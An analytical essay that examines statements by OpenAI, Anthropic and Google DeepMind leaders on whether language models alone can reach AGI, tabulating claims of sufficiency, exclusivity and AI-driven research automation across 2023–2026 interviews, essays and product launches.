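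Altman returned to the physics test that September, in a public conversation with the physicist David Deutsch. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, he suggested that language models like GPT might solve quantum gravity within a few years. In 2023 he had used new physics as an example of what imitating human text would never achieve. By 2025 he thought a GPT model might manage it, but by then the training of GPT models had changed to include a large amount of RL.

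Altman gives RL a great deal of credit in *Ten years* (2025), his essay for OpenAI's anniversary. He picks out three results from 2017: a program that learned by RL to play the video game Dota, a language model that had picked up meaning as well as grammar, and RL from human preferences. He says OpenAI needed to scale up each of them. Only one of the three is next-token prediction. As a founder's account written eight years later, the essay may simplify events, but it suggests that OpenAI does not think pretraining alone is enough.

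### How many breakthroughs remain

In February 2026, Forbes published a profile in which Altman said "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days after saying this, he told the reporter he had meant it as a spiritual statement, not a literal one. Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reproduces the passage, including his more careful estimate that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" and his comment, "I don't think we need a big one."

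This is Altman's most useful statement on sufficiency because he says both what is missing and roughly how much. He says that existing techniques are not enough, but that no breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer is needed. Hassabis's best guess two months earlier, by contrast, was that one or two breakthroughs of that size would be needed. Altman didn't say whether the result would still be a language model. A system produced by a series of medium-sized improvements to today's systems probably would be, at least in the loose sense in which people call ChatGPT one.

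Memory may be one of the improvements Altman had in mind. The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* (2025) reports that he most looked forward to an AI that could remember every detail of a person's life, and that OpenAI hoped to get there in 2026. OpenAI could build this into the harness, as a very good set of notes, without much new science. Building it into the model, as continual learning, would need a lot of new science.

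The Forbes remark also helps interpret the "new architecture" comment that Marcus took as a concession. Altman made that comment the same month at TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford, while suggesting what a young researcher might look for. That evening he also told second-year students that they would graduate into a world with AGI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). Someone who thought AGI required an undiscovered architecture would be unlikely to predict it that soon. Altman seems to have believed that a big breakthrough exists and would be valuable, but that AGI doesn't depend on it.

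He also described OpenAI's founding idea to the students: "Scaling deep learning seems to matter." OpenAI would push on it as far as possible and see what happened. This was again a bet on deep learning. Language models came later, with GPT-2, which he named as the first model to convince him that the scaling hypothesis was right.

| Altman's statement | Sufficiency | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
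| Cambridge, November 2023 | Doubted, for base models | Chosen bet asserted; necessity thought likely |
| *Reflections*, January 2025 | Blank, because he names no method | Blank |
| *Three Observations*, February 2025 | Thought likely, for a model in a harness | Blank |
| *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | Thought possible, for a model in a harness | Research automation asserted |
| Forbes, February 2026 | Denied for existing techniques; blank for improved language models | Blank |
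| TreeHacks, February 2026 | Blank | Research automation thought possible, if Marcus's bracketed words are right |

The exclusivity cell is blank in all six.

### What OpenAI closed in 2026

OpenAI launched its Sora video app on 30 September 2025. Within days, Altman wrote that people were making far more video than the company had expected, often for tiny audiences, and that OpenAI would "somehow" have to make money from this. By April 2026, OpenAI had shut down both the app and the model behind it, according to The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*. Kantrowitz opened his interview with Brockman by asking why OpenAI had shut them down.

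Brockman answered that OpenAI didn't have enough computing power. He said the company wouldn't have enough even for its two highest-priority uses of AI, a personal assistant and a system that can solve hard problems. He also said that developing Sora's separate branch alongside the GPT series was very hard to sustain while demand for every model exceeded what OpenAI could supply. The Decoder adds that the remaining Sora research, for robotics, would continue at a smaller scale and without consumer products.

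The explanation is believable. R&D World also describes Sora as very expensive, and Altman similarly said, in remarks reported by gentic.news, that a few times in its history OpenAI had seen something work so well that it had to "stop a bunch of other projects". Neither man said that video models had failed as a route to AGI.

Kantrowitz then asked why OpenAI was betting on the GPT models when Sora had been making real progress. The sentence about AGI comes from the middle of Brockman's reply. He first complained that the field offers "too much opportunity", because almost any sound idea gives good results. He then turned to the debate over how far text models can go, and said that OpenAI had definitively answered the question: "it is going to go to AGI". Finally, he returned to the difficulty of allocating compute and said that the choice was about "sequencing and timing", not the relative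 importance of the two branches.

### Whether Brockman meant language models alone

There are good reasons to read the interview this way. Kantrowitz asked about a specific rival method, and Brockman replied that text models had settled the matter. Brockman's "definitively" and "is going to" are much stronger than Hassabis's "could". He speaks for OpenAI, which had just acted on the same view by closing the rival product. He was also enthusiastic about unification, saying that speech, images and text all fit within "one technological envelope" and that this was what the "general" in artificial general intelligence meant.

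Brockman also gave pretraining much of the credit. When Kantrowitz asked why people suddenly began trusting models to write code for hours on their own in December 2025, Brockman said that much of it came down to better base models. He said a stronger base model also makes every later stage of training easier, because it learns faster and makes fewer mistakes along the way. Pachocki has since made a more detailed case for pretraining in his essay on perplexity. A critic could conclude that OpenAI treats next-token prediction as the main source of progress and everything else as secondary.

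But Brockman had already said that developing the GPT series "doesn't just mean text". His account of training is even harder to reconcile with scaling next-token prediction alone. He said the big shift had been away from training a "cerebral system on its own, just making it bigger", and towards having the model try things out and learn from how people use it. He insisted that pretraining was still valuable, but said that OpenAI no longer makes its base models as large as it could, because it has to run them many times for RL and then serve them to customers. A lab that relied only on larger pretraining runs would have less reason to limit the size of its base models.

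Brockman also referred to RL when explaining what the models still lacked. OpenAI had become very good at training on tasks it could measure, such as mathematics and programming. A poem is much harder to grade, so the model gets less useful practice at writing one. He proposed having AI systems do the grading against a written rubric. Progress then depends on good scoring, a limit of RL that more text would not remove. He had taken a similar position the year before in an interview around the release of GPT-5, Latent Space's *Greg Brockman on OpenAI's Road to AGI*. Its description pairs OpenAI's plan for reaching AGI with the question of why RL "is still scaling".

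His definition of AGI weakens the claim further. He said that OpenAI was 70–80% of the way to AGI, but he was measuring against intellectual work on a computer, which excludes robotics. He would have had trouble making the same claim under a definition that included most physical work, since he had just assigned robotics to the Sora research.

The fairest entry for sufficiency is therefore "asserted", in the column for a model in a harness. Brockman claimed that a GPT model trained on several kinds of data, given a great deal of RL and connected to tools and memory, will be able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do at a computer. The Decoder's headline, which refers to "GPT reasoning models", describes that system fairly accurately. An article that said "OpenAI thinks text prediction will produce AGI" would put the claim three columns too far to the left.

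Brockman's claim is still bold and open to challenge. R&D World contrasts it with Marcus's objection to what he calls the "LLM hypothesis", the idea that the mind works in one way, by predicting sequences from large amounts of data. Marcus holds that different parts of the mind work differently, and he prefers hybrid systems with specialised modules. Brockman doesn't claim that the mind works like a GPT model, so the label only loosely fits his view. But if some faculty does need its own mechanism, building everything on one technology is a mistake, and adding RL won't necessarily correct it.

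### Why the interview falls short of exclusivity

Brockman never said that other methods would fail. He said that any idea can give "some pretty good results" as long as it is "kind of mathematically sound", and he listed world models among the places where deep learning can discover the rules behind the data. Good results aren't AGI, and he didn't say that world models would get there, but his remarks suggest that he doesn't think the alternatives are all hopeless.

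Brockman's stated reason for closing Sora is better evidence. He said, in effect, that OpenAI had too little compute to pursue all its promising options. If the company had believed that video models could never lead to AGI, it could have dropped them from its AGI research however much compute it had. Executives rarely insult a product they have just closed, particularly when they want to keep the researchers who built it, so his kind words about Sora don't prove that he rates world models highly. But the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that he thinks they'll fail, and nothing in the interview supports that claim.

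Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether OpenAI might miss something by doubling down on text models. "Absolutely, yes," Brockman said. He explained that a lab has to make a bet, and that OpenAI had started by asking which path to AGI it believed in and then focused hard on it. He compared a company's projects to vectors, which cancel out when they point in random directions and add up when they point the same way. This argument supports choosing one approach, but it would apply equally well to a company that had chosen world models.

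Brockman's phrase "the path to AGI that we believe in" is compatible with thinking that other paths exist, even though it refers to a single path. He introduced the phrase as an example of a bet that could go wrong.

| Claim | Brockman, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Asserted, for a model in a harness |
| Exclusivity | Blank, though his remarks lean against it |
| Necessity | Blank |
| Chosen bet | Asserted |
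| Research automation | Thought likely, for a model in a harness |

Two months later both men were defending scaling again. At Stanford, Altman said that betting against the scaling of language models felt "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. This reply to critics such as LeCun is his most combative statement on the subject. But in the same talk he said that world models matter for things like robotics, and that language models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that require good judgment. He was predicting that language models would keep improving, which is a weaker claim than saying that they alone are enough to reach AGI.

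Brockman told an audience that month that scaling laws showed no wall in sight, according to the summary of *Big Technology AI Summit (full)* (2026). He added that the progress had continued for 70 to 80 years. Large language models have existed for only a small part of that time, so he, like Amodei, must have been using "scaling laws" to cover much more than language models.

### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Reports differ on how far he went. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met their definition. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes a more tentative line from the same briefing, that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are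 now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), omits these qualifications.

Siegler thinks that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. The timing seems to support this, since a product launch is a poor occasion for a careful claim. But the remark does make clear what kind of system Brockman means. In April he had predicted that the GPT series would reach AGI, and in September he suggested that a particular GPT model might have done so.

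OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the product of years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, RL and alignment, the work of getting a model to do what people intend. It was the first model that OpenAI had pretrained on more than 100,000 graphics processors at its site in Texas. However, Fortune (2026) reports that when Brockman explained why the AGI era might be starting, he linked it to computer use, the ability to operate software as a person does, which he had been thinking about since he joined OpenAI in 2015. Computer use requires a harness that shows the model a screen and carries out its clicks, so the September remarks belong in the same category as the April interview.

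Even if everyone agreed that Astra was AGI, that would settle only the sufficiency row, and only under a definition that Astra meets.

### The automated AI researcher

OpenAI describes another of its goals much more precisely than AGI. When asked during a livestream on 28 October 2025 when AGI would happen, Altman said that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that OpenAI's goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). The intermediate target is an assistant at the level of a research intern by September 2026 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

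OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, announced that the company had reached the intermediate target of a research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. People still chose the priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

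These figures support the more modest part of the research automation claim, that agents built on language models speed up AI research. They provide little evidence about whether such agents will discover whatever AGI still lacks. To make such a discovery, an agent would have to choose the right question, and OpenAI's researchers were still mostly doing that kind of work themselves.

In April, Kantrowitz had asked Brockman whether OpenAI would tell the automated researcher to go and find AGI. "Something like that, to first order," he answered, and then described a system that could do the whole job of an OpenAI research scientist. This seems slightly inconsistent with his statement in the same interview that text models were already going to reach AGI. He may think that OpenAI already knows how to get there and the automated researcher will only speed up the work, or he may expect it to supply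 some of Altman's medium-sized breakthroughs.

OpenAI's description doesn't show which of these is right. The automated researcher is supposed to make "further progress on deep learning and alignment" and to enable repeated improvements, which sounds like refining a method that already works. But the company again wrote "deep learning", the broader term that Altman had used in 2024. An automated researcher that produced a deep-learning system nobody would call a language model would still fit the description.

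## Testing Anthropic's statements

Dario Amodei has said much more about when powerful AI will arrive and what it might do to the world than about how anyone will build it. The relevant material is a few sentences in his essays, about half an hour of a podcast from February 2026, and a long document on AI doing AI research that Anthropic published that June. Unlike OpenAI's statements, this material includes a direct remark about whether the final system has to be a language model.

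### The technical route in the essays

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and government. He set aside the question of what powerful AI would look like as "a huge topic in itself", but he did give a definition, which begins with a model "likely similar to today's LLMs in form" (large language models). He added that it might have a different architecture, involve several interacting models or be trained differently.

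The word "likely" supports a sufficiency rating of "thought likely". The entry belongs in the harness column because the definition also gives the system audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. The exceptions count against exclusivity, since someone who was sure that only a language model could reach the goal wouldn't add that the system might be something else.

That doesn't show that he rates the alternatives highly. A model with a different architecture could still be a language model, as older LSTM models were. The exception for different training matters more, because learning to continue text is what makes a program a language model.

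In his January 2026 essay on AI risk, Amodei repeated the whole definition, including the exceptions. By then he thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, so he could have dropped the exceptions if he had come to think them unnecessary, though he may just have reused an old paragraph. Near the end he claimed more broadly that the formula for powerful AI is "incredibly simple" and that it almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and raw computation. He thought its creation was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor.

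A critic could reasonably quote this as a claim that some kind of scaling is enough to reach AGI, but it is much harder to read as a claim that scaling is the only route. Amodei was arguing that nobody can stop the technology, because if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. That argument is stronger if many methods work, because governments could more easily control the technology if it depended on one narrow method.

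In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to slow down. He names no architecture or training method in his reasons or his three-step plan. The extra time would go to operations, alignment, interpretability and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. An essay on safety policy doesn't need to discuss architectures, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

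### The "big blob of compute"

Amodei gives his theory of why AI improves in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcast interview from February 2026. He said he still believed a hypothesis he had written down in 2017 and called "The Big Blob of Compute". It holds that clever techniques don't matter very much and that only a few things do. From memory, he listed seven:

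- the amount of raw computing power
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data, which has to cover a broad range
- how long training lasts
- an objective function that can "scale to the moon"
- two factors, normalisation and conditioning, that keep the arithmetic stable in a very large run

An objective function is the score that training is meant to improve. It scales if the model can keep learning useful things from it as the model gets better and the run gets longer. Next-token prediction does this well because any new passage of text already contains the correct answers. Amodei also counts RL as a scalable objective, whether the reward comes from a checkable result or from people's ratings.

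He offers this only as a pattern he has observed, and compares it with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go and speech recognition had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, only for general methods with more computing power to overtake them. General methods can keep improving as computing power gets cheaper, whereas a clever trick tends to help only once.

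Amodei's example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 trained on a small body of literary text, and getting better at that text didn't help it much elsewhere. He said generalisation appeared once OpenAI trained on a broad scrape of the internet. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern by doing a rough linear regression, which nobody had taught it.

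Amodei's hypothesis wasn't specific to language models. When he wrote it, GPT-1 was one project among many, alongside robotics and the RL systems that played Go and Dota. If cleverness matters little and the factors he listed matter a lot, a quite different system with all of those factors should also work, which counts against the claim that language models are the only route to AGI. Amodei went further in an aside on neuroscience in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that he had always seen the scaling hypothesis as a high-level explanation of how intelligence works and how it evolved so easily. Because this explanation also covers brains, it implies that language models aren't the only route to intelligence.

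But the same hypothesis gives a lab a reason to ignore its critics. Amodei lists "we need a new method to do something" among the things that don't matter very much, and LeCun and Marcus have made a similar claim about new methods for years. Amodei acknowledged in 2024 that the scaling hypothesis wasn't fully accepted even within AI.

The public has only Dario Amodei's recollection of what he wrote in 2017. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* accepts that he isn't misrepresenting it, but says his earlier predictions about coding progress were too aggressive.

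### Whether RL is the same kind of scaling

Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, said on the same podcast in May 2025 that the biggest development of the previous year was that RL on language models had finally worked. He said that with the right feedback loop it could reach the reliability of a human expert, but that researchers had so far shown this conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics.

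Nine months later Amodei made a broader claim, that Anthropic was seeing RL scale the same way as pretraining, across a wide variety of tasks. He pointed to other companies' reports that scores on mathematics contests are log-linear in the length of training, the same relationship as in Altman's formula for intelligence. For example, if one tenfold increase in training raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, the next raises it to 70%. The gains have to shrink before the score reaches 100%, and developers then need a harder test.

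The evidence for RL scaling is weaker than the evidence for pretraining, where published curves cover many orders of magnitude. Patel objected that nobody had published a scaling law for RL. Amodei's reply relied on other companies' contest results and on Anthropic's unpublished ones, so outsiders can't check how far the pattern extends beyond tasks with clear answers.

Patel also raised an objection that he loosely attributed to Sutton: a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn Excel or a web browser. If labs have to build those environments, they may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei answered that the aim isn't to teach every skill separately. He said RL began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. He expects it to generalise as it broadens, as pretraining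 did between GPT-1 and GPT-2.

He conceded part of the objection. Models train on trillions of tokens, and no person ever reads that many words, so people must learn more efficiently. He suggested that pretraining does some of the work that evolution did for the brain, since a model, unlike a baby, starts from random numbers. He called the difference a genuine puzzle and guessed that it probably doesn't matter, which his critics dispute. If the inefficiency only makes training expensive, more spending can overcome it. If it means the model lacks some ability, more training may not close the gap.

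Amodei gave 90% odds of a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for powerful AI, within ten years. His one fundamental uncertainty was about the feedback loop that Douglas mentioned, for tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. He said he was almost certain that there was a reliable path even for these, because training on checkable tasks already improves performance on others.

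### Whether AGI needs continual learning

Patel pressed hardest on continual learning. He said his human video editors know his taste and his audience after six months, and he asked when a model could learn such skills on the job. For years he had built tools around language models for tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He rated their work at perhaps seven out of ten, and he could not help them improve as he would an employee.

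Amodei answered that a model may not need to learn in the way an employee does. Pretraining and RL give it far broader knowledge than any person has. It can also learn within its context, the text available to it while it works. A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. An AI editor could study Patel's earlier interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, then ask questions. A programming agent that reads a whole codebase takes in at once what a new employee might need six months to absorb.

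Patel replied that programming is a special case because the codebase records in writing most of what a newcomer has to learn, and few other jobs have such a record. This seems right, but it is still unclear how much of an editor's tacit knowledge a model could reconstruct from the records that do exist.

When an interviewer asked, in effect, whether existing methods would be enough, Amodei said that these two kinds of learning "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses, but that he didn't know for sure and there might be gaps. In another interview that month, he said he was skeptical that continual learning is needed at all, and raised the possibility that leaving it out could make AI safer.

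That is a weaker claim than his 90% forecast, which covers every way of getting there within ten years, including methods that don't exist yet. The claim that today's methods are enough as they stand counts as "thought possible". The 2024 definition counts as "thought likely" because a system can resemble today's language models in form and still contain something new.

Anthropic is working on continual learning anyway, and Amodei saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He mentioned longer contexts as one approach and called this an engineering problem. Patel was doubtful because context lengths had grown quickly up to GPT-4 Turbo and then stayed roughly level, and users reported that models got worse as the context filled up. Amodei thought this decline could come from training a model on short contexts and then running it on long ones.

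### Models that do AI research

Amodei's view of using AI to do AI research has changed more than his view of scaling. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he expected powerful AI to help create even more powerful AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine. In February 2026 he told Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. By September he thought the recent acceleration was mainly due to AI helping to build its successors.

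Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The experiments are more informative than the volume of code. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

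In a more open-ended project, agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

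Anthropic is least sure about models' ability to choose the problem. It looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better, and another Claude model did the judging, so the trend across models is more informative than the 64% figure.

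Amodei referred Patel to Amdahl's law, which shows why the part left to people matters. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't make the job go more than five times faster, because people still do the other 20% at the old speed. If people's share falls to 5%, the limit rises to 20 times.

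Anthropic argues roughly that models could speed up research enormously without ever learning to choose its direction. It says that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could give a model the judgment to choose research problems. In one of its scenarios they can't, and progress stalls until somebody finds a new idea, perhaps an architecture to replace the Transformer. Anthropic considers that scenario unlikely, but it would have no reason to describe it if it were committed to the view that current methods are enough.

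Some academics doubt the more basic claim that anything dramatic is under way. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who says the big companies are jumping on a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he expects AI to keep progressing, and that progress may or may not speed up.

Even if Anthropic is right about the pace, its forecast leaves open what the final system will be. A model that could "autonomously design its own successor", as Anthropic puts it, might find better data for a Transformer or a learning rule that makes Transformers obsolete. Anthropic's published experiments mostly show models improving things within a framework that people had set, which is better evidence that models can refine the current approach faster than that they can discover a new one.

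Anthropic has started to restrict its use of new models to improve later ones. In a second essay on pacing, Amodei promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it to improve future models' capabilities (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström considers the offer extremely inadequate. If it took six more generations to reach a dangerous level, the waits would total 84 days.

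Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a similar speed limit among the principles that Amodei wants in law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the legal wait would be 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's delay suggests that the next Claude will still start with a large pretraining run, whatever the models' research eventually produces.

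| Statement | Sufficiency | Exclusivity | Research automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of powerful AI, 2024 and January 2026 | Thought likely, for a model in a harness | Not asserted; other designs thought possible | Blank |
| Interview with Patel, February 2026 | Thought possible, for existing methods | Blank, though the hypothesis leans against it | Thought likely |
| *When AI builds itself*, June 2026 | Thought possible, for existing methods | Blank | Thought likely |

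### A narrow range of products

Anthropic sells Claude and tools built around it, such as the programming agent Claude Code. It has never had a video generator or a world model, whereas OpenAI had to close its video generator, Sora, to concentrate on its GPT models. Judged by its products, Anthropic is the most focused on language models of the three best-known labs.

Anthropic has ordinary business reasons to stick to language models. Amodei told Patel that the company sells mainly to other businesses, whose spending is steadier than consumers', and that it spends somewhat less on compute than some rivals. Businesses have also been buying Claude Code unusually fast. Anthropic might therefore make the same choice even if its leaders thought a world model had a fair chance of reaching AGI.

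Critics can answer that a commitment like this is as good evidence of what Anthropic believes as an explicit statement would be. Amodei risks nothing by writing that powerful AI "might" have a different architecture, whereas putting a whole company behind one family of models costs billions, and people usually reveal more about their beliefs when they have money at stake. On this view, he would insure against the other possibilities if he took them seriously. Amodei does limit how much compute Anthropic buys, because he thinks being wrong about revenue growth by a single year could bankrupt the company. But he described this as protection against customers adopting AI slowly, and said he was much more confident about the technology.

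Anthropic's spending makes it more believable that Amodei thinks language models will "likely" be sufficient for powerful AI. A lab that expected them to stop well short of that would be unlikely to build everything on them, unless it cared only about sales. But the spending is weak evidence that Anthropic considers language models the only route, because a lab that backs only its best option would spend the same way whether it gave world models a fair chance of success or none.

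Anthropic can also rely on other companies to explore the alternatives. It built its business on the Transformer, which Google researchers invented. If someone else shows that a different design works, Anthropic can try to copy it, although it would start late and might lack the right staff or data.

Amodei's own hypothesis could also explain why Anthropic hasn't spread its money across several methods. If methods matter much less than compute, data and a scalable objective, he may see little risk in relying on one. That judgment would be questionable if LeCun or Marcus is right about what language models lack, but he could make it without believing that the other methods would fail.

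## Testing Google DeepMind's statements

Of the three best-known labs, Google DeepMind has most openly doubted that today's language models are enough for AGI. Demis Hassabis expressed this doubt several times in January 2026. He was much more certain that AGI will contain a large foundation model, which is a model trained on very broad data that developers can adapt to many uses. None of the remarks by Altman, Brockman or Amodei discussed above is as definite about what AGI must contain.

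Hassabis was the lab's chief executive at the time, so he spoke with its authority. Later in 2026 he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the lab day to day. Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

### "One or two" breakthroughs

Hassabis gave his fullest answer in an interview recorded at Davos, which Kantrowitz (2026) published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. Kantrowitz said that developers had added tricks to language models that still can't remember what they learn. Hassabis replied that AGI "maybe" needs one or two more big breakthroughs. He expected them in areas such as continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context window, and long-term reasoning and planning.

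He then described two camps. One thinks scaling up existing ideas will be enough, and the other thinks AGI also needs one or two really big innovations. He said he would probably be in the second "if you were to push me." He added that scaling up involves innovation too, so he was doubting that even steady improvements to the current approach would reach AGI.

That statement expresses doubt rather than denial, and the number isn't firm either. He told Bloomberg that one or two breakthroughs might be left, or "maybe a small handful, less than five", according to a summary by Stellar Moments. This sounds more like a rough estimate of how much remains than a count of known obstacles.

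He said he was sure foundation models would be the key component of the final AGI systems, and that the only debate in his mind was whether they are "a key component or the only component". He disagrees with LeCun about this much more than Kahn's report from the same week suggests.

In a joint session with Amodei at Davos, Hassabis attached a condition to his list of missing abilities. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, he said that researchers will have to solve world models and continual learning if self-improvement alone doesn't "deliver the goods". Taken literally, this means that people may not have to make the breakthroughs, because AI systems that do AI research might make them or find a way around them. He wasn't confident about that. He could see self-improvement working in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer quickly, but he thought that in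 messier fields it might require AGI, in which case self-improvement in those fields couldn't be what first gets a lab to AGI.

### How much depends on his definition

Hassabis's definition of AGI is also very demanding, because it requires a system to match even the greatest scientists and artists. He told Kantrowitz that AGI would have to come up with a theory like general relativity, or a new genre of art as Picasso did, and that he would also require physical intelligence. He said today's systems were nowhere near this, however many open mathematics problems they solve, because posing a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than proving one. In an earlier interview, he also required consistency, since models that are very strong at some tasks remain surprisingly weak at others.

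Kantrowitz suggested a system like this would count as superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because individual people have done all of these things. He therefore doubts current methods partly because he doubts they can produce an Einstein. He could accept everything Brockman says about computer work and still say AGI is years away.

Hassabis's forecasts got shorter during 2026. In January he gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and by May he was talking of four years or less. That month he closed Google's developer conference by saying humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He told Semafor that by "singularity" he meant the era we are in. He called AGI "close at hand" in his later message to staff. These remarks are about timing, and he didn't say in them that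 any of the missing pieces had arrived.

### Whether the missing pieces lie outside language models

Hassabis's doubt counts against language models only if the breakthroughs produce something other than a language model. He thinks the best work on continual learning so far is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Games are far simpler than the real world, and he wants to blend those techniques with foundation models. He described Personal Intelligence, a feature Google had just released, as baby steps. He wants learning that changes the model over time instead of placing a user's data in its context window, and he said nobody had worked out how to do that yet.

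Hassabis's plan for world models is similar. In a CNBC interview on 15 January, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), he described Google's video generator, Veo, as a stepping stone. It learns from millions of hours of video that objects fall and liquids flow. But it captures surface patterns, and a robot needs a deeper model that runs fast enough to use while deciding what to do. He told Kantrowitz that world models would be essential for AGI because they would let a system plan over very long periods.

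Hassabis wants to combine world models with language models, whereas LeCun presents world models as the replacement. Google built Gemini to handle images and video from the start, and Hassabis said the plan was to "eventually converge that all into one model". The description of *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely* (2026), an episode of CNBC's podcast The Tech Download, likewise says that world models will probably converge with today's language models.

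If the plan works and a future Gemini that predicts text, video and the results of actions reaches AGI, Google could truthfully say that it had needed world models. OpenAI could say, with some justification, that a multimodal language model had been enough, since Brockman already counts speech and images as part of the GPT family. The labs might disagree more about what to call the system than about how to build it. They would disagree in substance if the world model had to stay a separate component with its own way of learning.

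### Vinyals, Brin and Kilpatrick

The Decoder reports that in May 2026 Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini programme, called current models strong at code and mathematics. He said he would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thought they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

Vinyals's remark describes current models. He didn't say that more training along the same lines would fail to supply the missing abilities, so the sufficiency cell stays blank. The show notes for his interview that month, Unsupervised Learning's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, say that Google has "uniquely bet on" world models as a path to AGI. "A path" would count against exclusivity if Vinyals had said it, but the wording is the podcast's.

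In June, somebody at AGI House, a meeting place for AI developers in Silicon Valley, asked Google co-founder Sergey Brin whether Transformers are sufficient for AGI. He said that with modifications they could be, according to the summary in CEOInterviews.AI's *Sergey Brin* (2026). That is more optimistic than Hassabis's best guess, but the two are compatible if one of Hassabis's breakthroughs is a modification to the Transformer. A Transformer also doesn't have to be a language model, since it can learn from video or protein sequences.

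In the CEOInterviews.AI summary, Brin defines AGI as AI that can improve itself, and acknowledges that other people use a broader definition that includes dealing with the physical world. Hassabis is one of those people, so a system with no body could meet Brin's definition but not Hassabis's. The headline of Liang (2026), *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*, instead presents the physical world as what Brin himself thinks AGI lacks.

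Brin also said that Google's specialised models were converging on its general ones, which he wouldn't have predicted at the start. He said Google used to need a separate model for each scientific problem, and now Gemini can be the best available at mathematics. Training on code improves its mathematical reasoning, and vice versa. He said protein folding still needs its own model.

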